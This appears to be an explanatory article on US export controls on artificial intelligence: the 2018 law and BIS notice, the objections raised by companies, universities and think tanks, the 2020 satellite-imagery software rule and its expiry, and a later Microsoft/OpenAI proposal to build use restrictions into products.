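# The 2018 US notice on emerging technologies and the dispute over export controls on artificial intelligence

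## The 2018 law and the notice that listed artificial intelligence

Export controls restrict what people and companies may send to foreign countries or share with foreign citizens. Three US departments run them. According to *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025), the Treasury enforces sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department controls "dual-use" items, which are commercial products that also have military or similar applications. Commercial artificial intelligence (AI) mostly falls to Commerce, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

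On 19 November 2018 BIS published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which a US agency uses to ask the public for information before it drafts a rule. BIS wanted help identifying "emerging technologies" that should require an export licence, and the areas it listed for consideration covered most of AI. The notice imposed no requirements. How a resulting rule might have affected a company or laboratory depends on how the EAR work.

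### How a US export control works

The EAR cover physical goods, software and technology. On its *Emerging Technologies* page, BIS defines "technology" as the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. Someone can share this know-how in conversation.

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of the items it has singled out. Each entry has a five-character classification number (ECCN), which *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains. In 3E001, the 3 stands for electronics, the E for technology (A would be equipment, D software), and the last three digits show that the reason for control is national security. The exporter then looks up the reason for control on the Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons across the top. An X in the cell means the export needs a licence unless an exception applies. BIS's sample case is a $10,000 item bound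 for Chad. The chart has an X for Chad under the relevant national security column and none under anti-terrorism. One X is enough to require a licence, and the exception for low-value shipments does not apply because its limit for this item is $5,000.

The chart does not apply to most items. As the International Trade Administration notes in *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)*, most of what falls under the EAR has no entry of its own and goes into a residual class called EAR99. An EAR99 item needs a licence only if it is going to an embargoed or sanctioned country, to a prohibited user or into a prohibited use. "Embargoed" here refers to a broad trade embargo, like the one on Iran. The United States has only an arms embargo on China, so a company can ordinarily send EAR99 technology there without a licence.

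Under *§ 734.13 Export*, the section of the EAR that defines the term, a company also exports when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats this "deemed export" as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, or releases to green card holders, refugees or people with political asylum. BIS justifies the deemed export rule in its *Deemed Export FAQs* by saying that there is no better way to pass on design know-how than to work next to someone in a laboratory or on a factory floor.

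Published information is not subject to the EAR, except for some encryption code. Neither is fundamental research, which BIS defines in *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The definition applies equally to company and university laboratories. Once the researchers or their employer decide to keep a result proprietary, it becomes subject to the EAR. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so controlled technology given to a researcher stays controlled.

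### An example: a Chinese engineer and a speech recogniser

Suppose a US company hires an engineer from China, on a work visa, to improve its speech recognition software. BIS does not regulate the hiring itself, but when the company shows her the source code and unpublished design notes, it makes a deemed export to China. Neither exclusion applies, because the code and notes are proprietary.

If no entry on the Commerce Control List describes the technology, it is classified as EAR99 and the company needs no licence, but it must still check who will receive the technology and what the work is for. BIS's FAQs give the example of engineers from an Indian organisation on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that it considers a risk. An American company may hire a former employee of that organisation and share unlisted technology with them without a licence, but it needs one to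 share the technology with an engineer on sabbatical, because BIS regards anything the engineer learns as having gone to their employer. The company would presumably also need a licence for someone on leave from a listed Chinese institute.

If BIS puts speech recognition technology on the list with a licence requirement for China, the company must apply for a licence before she sees anything the entry covers. Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), the company sends in her passport, visa and work authorisation. It writes a letter that identifies the technology by ECCN, describes what she will do with it and where, and mentions any comparable technology abroad. It also sends a résumé that accounts for every gap and lists any military service, and a plan for keeping the technology away from foreign staff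 who have no licence for it. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. These include a yearly report on her visa and employment and her written promise not to pass the technology on.

A listing would therefore have made her wait for a government decision before doing the job, but would not in itself have barred her from it. Each application covers one person, so a company with a dozen Chinese engineers on the project would have filed a dozen applications. A university group that publishes all its speech research would not have had to file any for its results.

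### Where Section 1758 came from

The legal basis for the notice is Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which began as part of a plan to reform the review of foreign investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies chaired by the Treasury Secretary, reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. David Hanke (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, described how Senator John Cornyn of Texas, for whom he worked, set out in 2016 to find the gaps in that review. The concern was China, and two kinds of deal in particular. American companies were forming joint ventures in China and teaching their partners how to make things, and Chinese-backed investors were buying stakes in American start-ups that were too small to give control but big enough for a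 board seat or access to technical details. A Defense Department study of January 2018 estimated that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 per cent of all venture deals between 2015 and 2017, and listed AI among the technologies that interested them.

Cornyn's bill of November 2017 would have let CFIUS review the joint ventures. Congress dropped that part and turned to export control instead. Hanke blames aggressive lobbying by companies with large operations in China, but the law firm Akin Gump, in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), described a consensus that investment review was the wrong tool. According to the firm, many harmless ventures would have needed clearance, and a company barred from sharing a design with a joint-venture partner could still have sold the same design outright.

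The point about outright sale is good, and Hanke does not really answer it in his testimony, but it does not explain a second change. The Senate's version of the bill would have let CFIUS decide for itself which further technologies were sensitive enough to justify reviewing a small investment. House negotiators removed that power and gave the decision to the Commerce Department, after what Hanke calls a burst of last-minute lobbying. Hanke was defending his own bill, but the Congressional Research Service (2026), which had no stake in it, also lists business pressure among the reasons provisions on outbound investment were dropped.

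The compromise became law on 13 August 2018 and used one list for both export controls and investment screening. A technology that officials identify under Section 1758 becomes subject to export controls. It also becomes a "critical technology", which allows CFIUS to review a minority stake in the company that develops it. Broad categories are attractive for screening investments because nobody knows which start-ups will matter, but they make export licensing more burdensome because vague wording can require companies to apply for licences for more engineers.

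### What the law requires

Section 1758, codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, orders the President to run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify emerging and foundational technologies. To qualify, a technology must be "essential to the national security of the United States", and existing controls must not cover it. Congress defined neither "emerging" nor "foundational". According to Hanke, foundational technologies are mature ones in which American companies still have valuable know-how, such as older generations of semiconductors, while emerging technologies are the sort that start-ups develop.

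Officials must take three things into account:

- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- what a control might do to its development in the United States;
- how effective a control would be in limiting its spread abroad.

Officials must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. Congress did not weight the factors, and none of them alone rules out a control. Akin Gump pointed out that officials may control a technology even if other countries are also developing it, though they must take that into account.

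Once officials have identified a technology, they have less discretion. Commerce "shall" establish controls, and at a minimum it must require a licence for any country under a US embargo, "including an arms embargo". The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* makes clear that this includes China, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) still counted China among the arms-embargoed countries in November 2026. The arms embargo makes no difference to the speech engineer while her work is EAR99. Had BIS identified speech recognition under Section 1758, it would have had to start with a licence requirement for China. It could have softened that requirement only through exceptions, some of which Congress wrote into the law itself, such as those for finished products on general sale and for contributions to technical standards.

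Congress also wanted other countries to adopt the controls. The Secretary of State must propose every identified technology to the relevant multilateral body, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member countries agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use goods. If the body has not added the technology within three years, the American control does not lapse automatically, but the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping it. Three years is tight, given Hanke's estimate that a Wassenaar control takes two to three years from start to finish.

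Little of this power was new. BIS could already impose controls on its own, and in 2012 it had created a temporary class of ECCNs for such cases, with a similar three-year period for gaining allies' support. Congress added an order to use the power and a requirement to report the results to Congress at least every 180 days.

### The notice of November 2018

BIS took its first public step three months after the law passed. *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) takes up less than two pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It lists fourteen categories of technology: AI and machine learning, biotechnology, quantum information and sensing, robotics, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonics, 3D printing, advanced materials, advanced computing, microprocessors, data analytics, logistics, navigation and timing, and surveillance. The AI category has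 eleven entries, more than any other.

| AI entry | Examples in the notice |
|---|---|
| Neural networks and deep learning | Classification, time series prediction, brain modelling |
| Reinforcement learning | None |
| Evolution and genetic computation | Genetic programming, genetic algorithms |
| Expert systems | Teaching systems, decision support systems |
| Planning | Game playing, scheduling |
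| Natural language processing | Machine translation |
| Speech and audio processing | Speech recognition and production |
| Computer vision | Image understanding, object recognition |
| Audio and video manipulation | Deepfakes, voice cloning |
| AI cloud technologies | None |
| AI chipsets | None |

These are fields of study and, for chips and cloud services, whole industries. An ECCN normally rests on technical parameters, but the AI entries have none. They specify no level of accuracy, processing speed or intended use. "Speech recognition" covers dictation on a phone, an airline's telephone menu and a tool for sorting intercepted calls, and the entry does not distinguish between them. Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls* (2018), published the same day, warned clients that the entries were the entire text, with no details to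 follow, and that BIS had not explained what security concern lay behind any of them.

BIS called the categories a "representative list" within which officials would look for "specific emerging technologies", and only for those they could control effectively without harming American leadership in science and industry. It was not proposing to control the categories themselves, and the list would have been unworkable as the text of a rule. BIS expected the exercise to lead to new ECCNs, which would appear in a proposed rule and go through another round of comments before taking effect.

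BIS also wrote that it did not seek to extend its authority to anything then outside the EAR, such as fundamental research, so openly published AI research was not a target. Akin Gump described the purpose as finding EAR99 technologies, which are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List, that belonged on the list. That made proprietary work a target. The firm read the notice as covering only know-how, not software or physical goods, but the first AI-specific control, in January 2020, was on software for analysing satellite imagery.

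BIS asked seven questions:

1. How should it define emerging technology?
2. What criteria would pick out the specific technologies that matter within each category?
3. What sources could it use to find them?
4. Which other categories deserved a look?
5. How far had these technologies come, in the United States and elsewhere?
6. What would specific controls do to American technological leadership?
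7. Was there a better approach, for instance one that took account of a technology's maturity?

The questions about foreign progress and American leadership correspond to factors in the law. BIS never asked directly whether a control would be effective in keeping the technology from spreading, although it restated that factor in the background to the notice. Congress wrote "essential" to national security, and BIS repeated the word in its introduction, but in three of the seven questions it asked about technologies "important" to national security, which is a much lower standard.

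Comments were first due on 19 December 2018, thirty days after publication. The law firm Akin Gump objected that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had allowed sixty days for far smaller matters, such as possible controls on spraying and fogging systems, and that the engineers and researchers who could answer were busy at the end of the year. Others also asked for more time, and on 14 December BIS extended the deadline to 10 January 2019, 52 days after publication. It received more than 200 comments.

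## What companies, universities and think tanks told the Commerce Department

Most commenters feared that broad rules could hamper innovation, according to *Department of Commerce’s Proposed Export Controls Deemed a Hazard to Innovation*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. That majority is weak evidence against broad rules, because a call for comments mostly attracts people who expect a rule to cost them money. Officials who worry about espionage can make their case inside government, where they can also use classified material. Commenters knew their own businesses, but the Semiconductor Industry Association (2019), the trade body of American chipmakers, conceded that its members had neither the government's security expertise nor its intelligence.

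### Old methods in worldwide use

The Center for Data Innovation (2018), a Washington think tank, urged Commerce to leave AI out altogether. Companies had used expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement, since at least the 1980s, and research on natural language processing went back to the 1950s. The Internet Association (2019), whose members included Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, said that language processing, object recognition, scheduling and game playing were already in commercial use around the world. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a digital rights group, compared controls on openly available AI to controls on electricity.

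These easily checked facts mean that controlling any of the fields as a whole would not make sense. But BIS was looking for specific technologies within each field, and an old field can contain new technologies. For example, the translation program that IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated in 1954 had very little in common with the neural networks that translated web pages in 2018.

Intel's objection was nearly the opposite of that of the Center for Data Innovation, which seemed to consider AI too old to control. In *What New US Export Controls Await in 2019?*, Intel managers Rittener and Roberts (2019) explained that the company had classed AI-related technologies as emerging and had argued that controls could slow a technology down precisely because it was not yet fully developed. Both objections could be right about different AI techniques, but BIS would then have needed to know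 which techniques each applied to. The Internet Association said that the comment period was too short for it to discuss specific technologies.

The Semiconductor Industry Association submitted a list of foreign developers, including Cambricon and Huawei's HiSilicon in China and Graphcore in Britain for AI chips, and Baidu in China for speech and audio processing. The list shows that American companies had foreign rivals, but not that the rivals were as good. The association admitted that companies rarely have complete information about a competitor's abilities. It suggested asking them instead which foreign firms could readily fill the gap if BIS imposed a control. That question is practical, but a company that wants to avoid a control has an incentive to name one.

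### Revenue and small firms

The Semiconductor Industry Association said that American chip companies spent an average of 18 per cent of their revenue on research, and could keep doing so only if they could sell abroad. The Center for Data Innovation made the same argument about AI, saying that foreign firms would take the lost sales and American firms would have less to spend on research. *Comments to U.S. Department of Commerce*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, added a political argument. Developers everywhere built on American platforms such as TensorFlow, an open-source machine learning library, and Amazon's cloud. R Street thought that these platforms helped to limit illiberal uses of AI, and that controls would weaken them against foreign competitors.

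Nobody estimated how much revenue a control would cost, and nobody could have without a draft rule. The argument is also hard to reconcile with another part of the chip association's comment. Like Akin Gump, the association read the notice as covering only know-how. On that reading, companies could have kept selling finished chips and AI products without a new licence, and would mainly have risked sales that depend on sharing design information with a customer. Those sales matter to chipmakers, who often work with equipment manufacturers long before a product ships, but they are only part of the business.

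Two groups reported harm that had already begun. The chip association's members said that some multinational customers were designing their products to avoid American chips. The association named no customers and acknowledged that some might have reasons unrelated to export controls. The US-China Business Council (2019), which represented more than 200 American companies, wrote that fear of the controls was already affecting company decisions, but it gave no examples.

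The claim about small firms is better supported. Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, called AI the "most troublesome" part of the notice in its *Comment on Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Review of Controls* (2019). It explained that many start-ups had never had to think about export controls because they did no military or encryption work. A wide range of start-ups used speech processing, for instance, the vast majority of them harmlessly. The National Venture Capital Association, which represents investors in such companies, called deemed export licences "a tremendous burden" for start-ups that recruit abroad, as Schwarber (2019) reported in *Research Stakeholders Urge Caution in Creating Export Controls for ‘Emerging Technologies’*.

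A licence application for one engineer takes much the same work whether the company employs fifty people or fifty thousand, so the burden is heavier for a small firm relative to its size. The Internet Association pointed out that hiring and research decisions often cannot wait for a licence, so the requirement can work as a ban even when BIS would have granted one. Engine's further claim that unclear rules deter investors is less secure, because it rests on a study that Engine co-published.

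### Foreign engineers and university laboratories

Many commenters expected deemed export licences to drive away foreign researchers. Matheny (2019), then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), noted in his comment, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, that more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants. He predicted that fewer leading researchers would come and that many would leave.

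The figure shows how much the industry relied on immigrants, but not how many of them lacked a green card and would have needed a licence. Chip companies already needed licences to show some controlled technology to certain foreign engineers, yet American firms still held about half of the world chip market. A graduate with offers in two countries could well turn down the American one if the licence took several months. But no commenter offered the obvious evidence, data on how often this had happened under the existing controls.

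The Internet Association and the chip association both asked BIS to exempt companies' own foreign employees. The chip association argued that employees had not been a concern in the congressional debate. The exemption would have spared the Chinese speech engineer and her employer the licensing procedure. It would also have removed the control where, according to BIS, know-how passes most easily.

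Universities objected even though BIS had promised to leave fundamental research alone. Five associations that together represented all major American research universities and medical schools welcomed the promise but warned that broad or vague controls would still impede research (Council on Governmental Relations, *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Regarding Review of Controls*, 2019). Joint projects with companies were the difficulty, because the exclusion for fundamental research does not cover the companies' proprietary technology.

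Steve Eisner, Stanford's director of export compliance, explained in Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* that Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other top universities do not accept export-controlled work, because every student must be able to take part regardless of citizenship. If BIS had listed speech recognition technology, for example, a company paying a university group to improve its unpublished speech recogniser would have needed a licence before a Chinese doctoral student could see it. The universities would have had to turn down such a project and its funding, or change their policy and, Eisner thought, risk putting off the best foreign applicants.

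This objection is stronger than the general forecasts about talent because it follows from how the rules work and from a policy the universities already had. It is unclear how much industry money was at risk, since neither Eisner nor the associations gave a figure.

### Unilateral controls and the satellite precedent

If other countries sell the same technology, a buyer blocked by an American export control buys it from a foreign company instead. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, and the Semiconductor Industry Association illustrated this with commercial satellites. In the late 1990s, after an apparent export violation, Congress required the government to control all commercial satellite technology as strictly as weapons, however harmless it was and wherever it was going. Companies in allied countries built competing products without those restrictions. In April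 2012 the State and Defense Departments reported to Congress that the controls were harming the American space industry and that easing them would serve national security.

This is the best evidence in the comments, because it comes from departments responsible for security and describes something that had already happened. It fits AI less closely than the two associations implied, because the satellite controls applied to every country and gave allied customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Section 1758 required licences only for embargoed countries, including China, and the chip association itself reminded BIS that it could tailor controls by country. A rule aimed at China would have given French or Japanese customers much less reason to avoid American suppliers.

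The Business Roundtable gave a second example, this one about China. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found American policy on exporting chip technology to China "unclear and inconsistent". Allies did not enforce similar controls, and according to the Roundtable, China still got the equipment and American manufacturers lost market share to Japanese ones.

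Several groups therefore wanted BIS to wait for other countries. The chip association and the US-China Business Council asked that no new unilateral control take effect until the relevant multilateral body had agreed to it. Sam Weiss Evans, who had studied such controls for more than a decade, estimated in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce* (2019) that up to four years could pass between identifying a technology and bringing other countries' controls into line. Evans concluded that the government should define only the narrowest band of technology, limited to what it could be sure no other nation would possess within that time. Waiting would have protected American sales but left the technology uncontrolled for years, and Congress had provided for unilateral controls in the meantime.

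Agreement among allies does not guarantee a good rule. The Center for Democracy & Technology cited as an example the Wassenaar states' 2013 controls on tools for breaking into computer networks. Security researchers use the same tools for defence, and it took three years to work out exemptions for them.

### A definition that little of AI would meet

On the same day, the university associations and the chip association proposed that BIS adopt the same definition of "emerging technologies". The wording is identical except for an error in BIS's name in the universities' letter. Neither letter mentions the other, but they were plainly based on one text, so their agreement should not count as two independent judgements.

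The table applies the main conditions to two kinds of natural language processing. One is general machine translation, an example from the notice. The other is an invented case, an unfinished method for translating intercepted phone calls in a single dialect.

| Condition | General machine translation | Method for intercepted calls |
|---|---|---|
| A specific core technology still in development | No, it is on sale worldwide | Yes |
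| BIS has demonstrated that it is essential to national security | No | Possible |
| "Required" to develop a specific weapon, intelligence or terrorist application | No, its uses are mostly civilian | Yes, for the parts peculiar to interception |
| Would give the United States a specific military or intelligence advantage | No | Possible |
| Neither available nor under development abroad | No | Only if no foreign laboratory is working on it |
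| Outside existing multilateral controls | Probably | Probably |
| A unilateral control would not harm American research on it | No | Doubtful if the team includes foreign engineers |
| A unilateral control would keep it from countries of concern | No | Doubtful |
| Allies would be likely to accept the control | Unlikely | Possible |

BIS would also have had to consider the full effect on the economy and could not have applied the definition to know-how for making or using products already in production.

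General machine translation fails almost every criterion, as it should. The hypothetical case is about as close to military use as language processing comes, but it would probably fail too, because a Chinese laboratory would only need to be working on the problem, even if it were years behind. The Semiconductor Industry Association had named Baidu as a leader in speech and audio processing and listed iFlytek, another Chinese company, for speech-processing chips.

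These standards went beyond the law, although the Council on Governmental Relations and its partners called them "no more than a distillation" of it. Congress told officials to consider foreign development and the effect on American research, but the associations wanted either one to be enough to rule out a control. BIS had described a technology as important if it had military or intelligence applications or could give the United States an advantage, and the associations required both. The Internet Association's definition left slightly more room for controls. It excluded technologies already available or in production abroad, but not those that foreign laboratories were still developing.

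### The case for controls

Under the commenters' definition, a control fails if a country of concern can eventually develop the technology itself. Supporters of controls often wanted only to delay that development. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, told Axios that controls can help the United States keep its advantage for as long as possible where it is ahead and the technology is hard to replicate. His colleague Elsa Kania said that China used legal and illegal methods to acquire technology and exploited gaps in American law.

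Congress had heard similar concerns at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Modernizing Export Controls* (2018). The chairman, Ed Royce, warned that gaps in the rules could let the know-how behind AI and robotics reach potential adversaries. Mario Mancuso, a former head of BIS, said that denying a technology to others works only if they want it and do not have it. He said globalisation had made that assumption outdated in many areas, but that for AI it was "still generally true". The trade associations said it was not true of the AI methods in the notice. Both may have been right, since Mancuso was speaking of AI in general and the associations of techniques in everyday use.

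Kari Bingen, a senior Defense Department official, told Congress that she supported stronger export controls but did not think that they and investment screening would be enough to stop a motivated adversary (Bingen 2018). The Center for Democracy & Technology went further and suggested that espionage might reduce controls to "mere window dressing". But stolen files are a poor substitute for the contact with engineers that deemed export licences regulate.

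Timing was the hardest point for the commenters to answer. Wolf (2018), who had been in charge of export controls at Commerce, described a camp that wanted the government to review many more foreign investments because technology changes quickly and foreign buyers were seeking it in its earliest stages. At that stage BIS can seldom point to a specific weapon, as the proposed definition would have required. By the time it can, the know-how may have spread. But officials cannot write a precise control on a technology if they cannot say what it is for. Evans concluded that the government needed other tools for such technologies and a public forum to debate them.

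IBM accepted part of the case for controls. In *CFIUS Reform*, Padilla (2018), its vice president for government affairs, told the Senate that there was "some justification" for concern about emerging technologies. He recommended using the temporary export classifications that BIS had created in 2012, with regular reviews to decide what to put in them. At the time, he was arguing against Cornyn's investment bill, which would have exposed many of IBM's foreign licensing and service deals to review, so a short export list would also have burdened the company less. According to Schwarber, IBM said in its comment on the notice that it had advocated controls on a "narrow list" and wanted them to focus on specific non-commercial applications.

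### CSET's ranking of control points

Matheny's comment for CSET, dated 10 January 2019, was among the most useful. He considered where in the production of AI export controls would work, and reached different conclusions for software, chips and the machines that make chips.

Matheny thought software was a poor point of control because it is easy to copy or steal and hard to define in law. It includes algorithms, model architectures, datasets and "parameter weights", the numbers a trained model has learned. He expected that vague wording would lead conscientious researchers to share too little, while unscrupulous ones would exploit it. He also expected controls to cut research funding and damage the government's fragile relationship with AI companies.

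Matheny made exceptions for tools that authoritarian states could misuse: AI products designed for police and intelligence services, components of automated censorship systems, and biometric technology suited to mass surveillance. BIS already controlled some police equipment, and Matheny proposed controls on particular users for the censorship components. The Semiconductor Industry Association also preferred to restrict users and uses of surveillance technology, because such technology relies on the same components as harmless products.

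Matheny judged controls on AI chips "not currently desirable." He argued that most exported chips would never threaten anyone's security, that continued sales would preserve American influence over buyers, and that controls would encourage China to make its own chips. As evidence, he cited American controls that stopped Intel from supplying Xeon processors for a Chinese supercomputer. China used processors of its own design instead, and less than a year and a half later its Sunway TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world. He said Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars and the Chinese industry gained as much.

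Matheny dated the episode to 2016, but the article he cited on Intel's losses appeared in April 2015. The short interval between the ban and China's replacement chip also weakens his argument. Companies normally need years to design a new processor, so Chinese engineers had probably begun before the ban. The case shows that China could replace an American chip in a prestigious state project, but it is much weaker evidence that the control caused China to do so. The chip controls that began in 2022 would provide a larger test.

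Matheny thought chip designs were no better a target for controls, because they are relatively easy to steal and many countries have the expertise. He saw manufacturing equipment as a better target because the machines are large, fragile and hard to smuggle, and building them takes decades of experience. They are also expensive. A set of the latest lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, cost $120 million, and the equipment for one factory typically cost over $10 billion. He wrote that existing controls on the machines had not led China to produce substitutes.

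That last point is weaker than it looks. The Business Roundtable said that allies had not enforced similar controls before 2002, and if so, China would have had little need to develop its own equipment. By Matheny's figures, American firms accounted for 47 per cent of the world's chip-making equipment, Japanese firms for 30 per cent and Dutch firms for more than 17 per cent, so much depended on Japan and the Netherlands. He did not explain how Washington would persuade them to join in.

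## The narrow result: one rule on satellite-imagery software, 2019 to 2022

At its annual conference in July 2019, BIS described a three-part review of AI. According to Pillsbury's *Update on U.S. Government Review of “Emerging and Foundational” Technologies*, officials were checking whether existing controls still covered new processors, looking for AI technologies that no control covered, and looking for very specialised applications that should be controlled. The law firm did not expect blanket controls. BIS promised a proposed rule on emerging technologies in "weeks, not months", but its first AI rule came six months later and covered a single kind of software.

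### From the comments to a rule

The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on the new law on 18 July 2019 and published the transcript as *Export Control Reform Implementation* (2020). Senator Jon Tester complained that nobody from the administration had come to testify. Nova Daly, who had once run the CFIUS process at the Treasury, said BIS was concentrating on "choke points". The committee's chairman, Mike Crapo, thought it very unlikely that BIS would designate all of AI.

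Eric Hirschhorn, who had headed BIS under President Obama, said a rule was hard to write because BIS could not simply forbid companies to send "advanced materials technology" to China. Exporters would not know what they could sell, and a jury would not know whether an exporter had broken the law. He quoted the line "a vague law is no law at all" from a recent Supreme Court opinion. He advised waiting until military uses became concrete and then controlling those uses, together with allies if possible. He was not sure that the exercise would "yield significant results".

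Ben Buchanan of CSET divided modern AI into algorithms, data and computing power. Researchers post their algorithms online, and companies already have reasons to guard their data. Computing power depends on physical hardware, and Buchanan thought officials could control hardware more easily, especially the machines that make AI chips.

By December BIS had drafted several narrow rules. Alper's *U.S. Finalizing Rules to Limit Sensitive Tech Exports to China, Others* described an internal status update that listed five, on cooling equipment for quantum computers, 3D printing for explosives, an advanced transistor design, chemicals for the nerve agent Novichok, and single-use reaction chambers. BIS planned to submit all five to international bodies before they took effect. A source told Alper that a sixth rule, on AI, would take effect in the United States without a comment period.

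### What the rule covered

BIS published the AI rule, *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), on 6 January 2020. It was an interim final rule, so it took effect the same day, and BIS accepted comments until 6 March.

The rule applied to geospatial imagery software, which works on pictures of the earth's surface such as satellite photographs. The software had to be "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network widely used to recognise objects in images, to analyse such pictures and "point clouds", which are sets of points with coordinates. It also had to meet all four of these conditions:

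1. It has a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive samples (the object of interest) and negative samples (other things).
2. It adjusts the positive samples to a common scale, colour and rotation, so that their pixels vary less.
3. It trains the network on both sets of samples to detect the object.
4. It then uses the trained network to find objects in the imagery by matching their rotational pattern with that of the positive samples.

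Rotation matters because a satellite sees a truck from above, and the truck may be facing in any direction.

BIS required a licence for every destination except Canada and decided applications case by case. The only exception was for certain shipments by or to US government agencies. The requirement went well beyond the minimum in Section 1758 and, like the old satellite controls, affected allies too. A French mapping company needed a licence to buy the software, and an American employer needed one before showing the source code to a French programmer on a work visa.

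The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *Artificial Intelligence Software Controlled for Export Including to Foreign National Employees* that getting a licence could take three months or more, and that companies might need one even to send bug fixes to existing customers abroad. The firm also noted that BIS had not added an entry for the related know-how. The employer could therefore presumably have explained the method to the French programmer without a licence, as long as it didn't reveal the code.

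BIS put the software in the 0Y521 series, a temporary class it had created in 2012. The Y stands for the letter of the product group, which is D for software, so the entry is 0D521. A listing lasts one year, and BIS may extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the control to the relevant multilateral body. If BIS has not moved the item to a permanent entry before the listing expires, the item normally becomes EAR99.

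### Two programs that find trucks

Two hypothetical programs find military trucks in satellite photographs. The first lets analysts mark a few dozen trucks and train their own detector. The second comes with a detector that a company has already trained, so it marks the trucks when the buyer loads a photograph.

| Requirement | Workbench | Finished detector |
|---|---|---|
| Specially designed for training a network on geospatial imagery | Yes | No |
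| Interface for collecting positive and negative samples | Yes | No |
| Adjusts samples for scale, colour and rotation | Yes | No, the company did this beforehand |
| Trains the network | Yes | No |
| Finds objects by matching rotational patterns | Yes | Yes |
| Needs a licence under 0D521 | Yes | No |

The finished detector falls outside the rule even though a foreign army could use it immediately. The workbench is more flexible because the army could retrain it to look for missile launchers, which is presumably why BIS chose to control this kind of tool. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said in Reuters' *U.S. Government Limits Exports of Artificial Intelligence Software* (2020) that officials wanted to stop American companies from helping China make better AI products for its military.

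Wilson Sonsini thought the rule probably did not cover software that lacked even one of the features, although a company could not avoid the rule by splitting the features between programs that worked together. A developer could have left out the rotation step and instead trained the network on copies of each truck image turned to many angles, which is a standard technique. BIS may describe items in this class by model number, and the four conditions are nearly that specific.

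Some companies still worried about the rule. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, published by the optics society SPIE, advised developers of self-driving vehicles to check whether it covered their products. Self-driving software often uses point clouds too, but a program that reads a car's own sensors would rarely have all four features.

### Whether the rule came from Section 1758

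Law firms disagreed about the rule's origin. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) found no direct tie to BIS's work on emerging technologies, while Wilson Sonsini thought the rule was probably a response to the 2018 law and notice. Reuters called it the first rule Commerce had completed under the law's mandate.

The text of the rule supports Hogan Lovells's reading. BIS relied on the 2012 procedure, cited the Export Control Reform Act as the general source of its powers, and mentioned neither Section 1758 nor "emerging technology". BIS used both terms two years later, when it extended the control in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). On its *Emerging Technology Division* page, BIS now lists 0D521 as its only unilateral control under Section 1758, alongside 46 multilateral ones.

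But that list is broad, because it includes five controls from May 2019 that the Wassenaar states had agreed to in 2018. Hirschhorn told the Senate that these were, strictly speaking, outside the new procedure. Alper's source gave better evidence in December 2019 by mentioning the AI rule together with the five rules that Commerce was preparing under the 2018 law. BIS most likely chose the software during the same review and used the older procedure because it was faster.

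The choice of procedure mattered later because a listing in the temporary class lapses unless BIS renews it, while a Section 1758 control needs no renewal.

### Expiry in January 2023

The government proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. Because of the pandemic, the member states did not formally meet in 2020 and had only limited discussions in 2021, so BIS extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022. The states never reached consensus. BIS could have kept the control beyond three years if its under secretary had found that doing so served national security or foreign policy. Instead, the control expired in January 2023, according to the BIS *Emerging Technology Division* page.

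The satellite-imagery rule is no longer in force, but the regulations are easy to misread because they still list the software. In June 2026, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still contained its full description, with 6 January 2023 as the date on which it would become EAR99. Expired entries can remain in the table, which also still contains an epoxy with a date in November 2016. An exporter can treat the software as EAR99 unless another entry covers it.

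### Controls built into the technology

In August 2020 BIS began a second round of comments, this time on foundational technologies. When the round closed in November, Microsoft and OpenAI submitted a proposal that also applied to AI. They objected to controls based on a technology's performance, because the same performance can serve good and bad uses. A facial recognition system, for example, can find a missing child or a dissident. They wanted the government to restrict particular users and uses instead, and companies to build those restrictions into their products.

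Under their plan, the government would decide who may use a sensitive technology and for what. The software would verify the user's identity, check whether the flow of information fitted an authorised use, and keep checking after the sale. "Tags" would apply the same restrictions to anything derived from the technology. Chips would contain a "hardware root of trust", a component that blocks the transfer of code or data without authorisation, similar to those that protect payments on phones and prevent cheating on game consoles. AI trained on earlier attempts to get round the rules would identify suspicious users.

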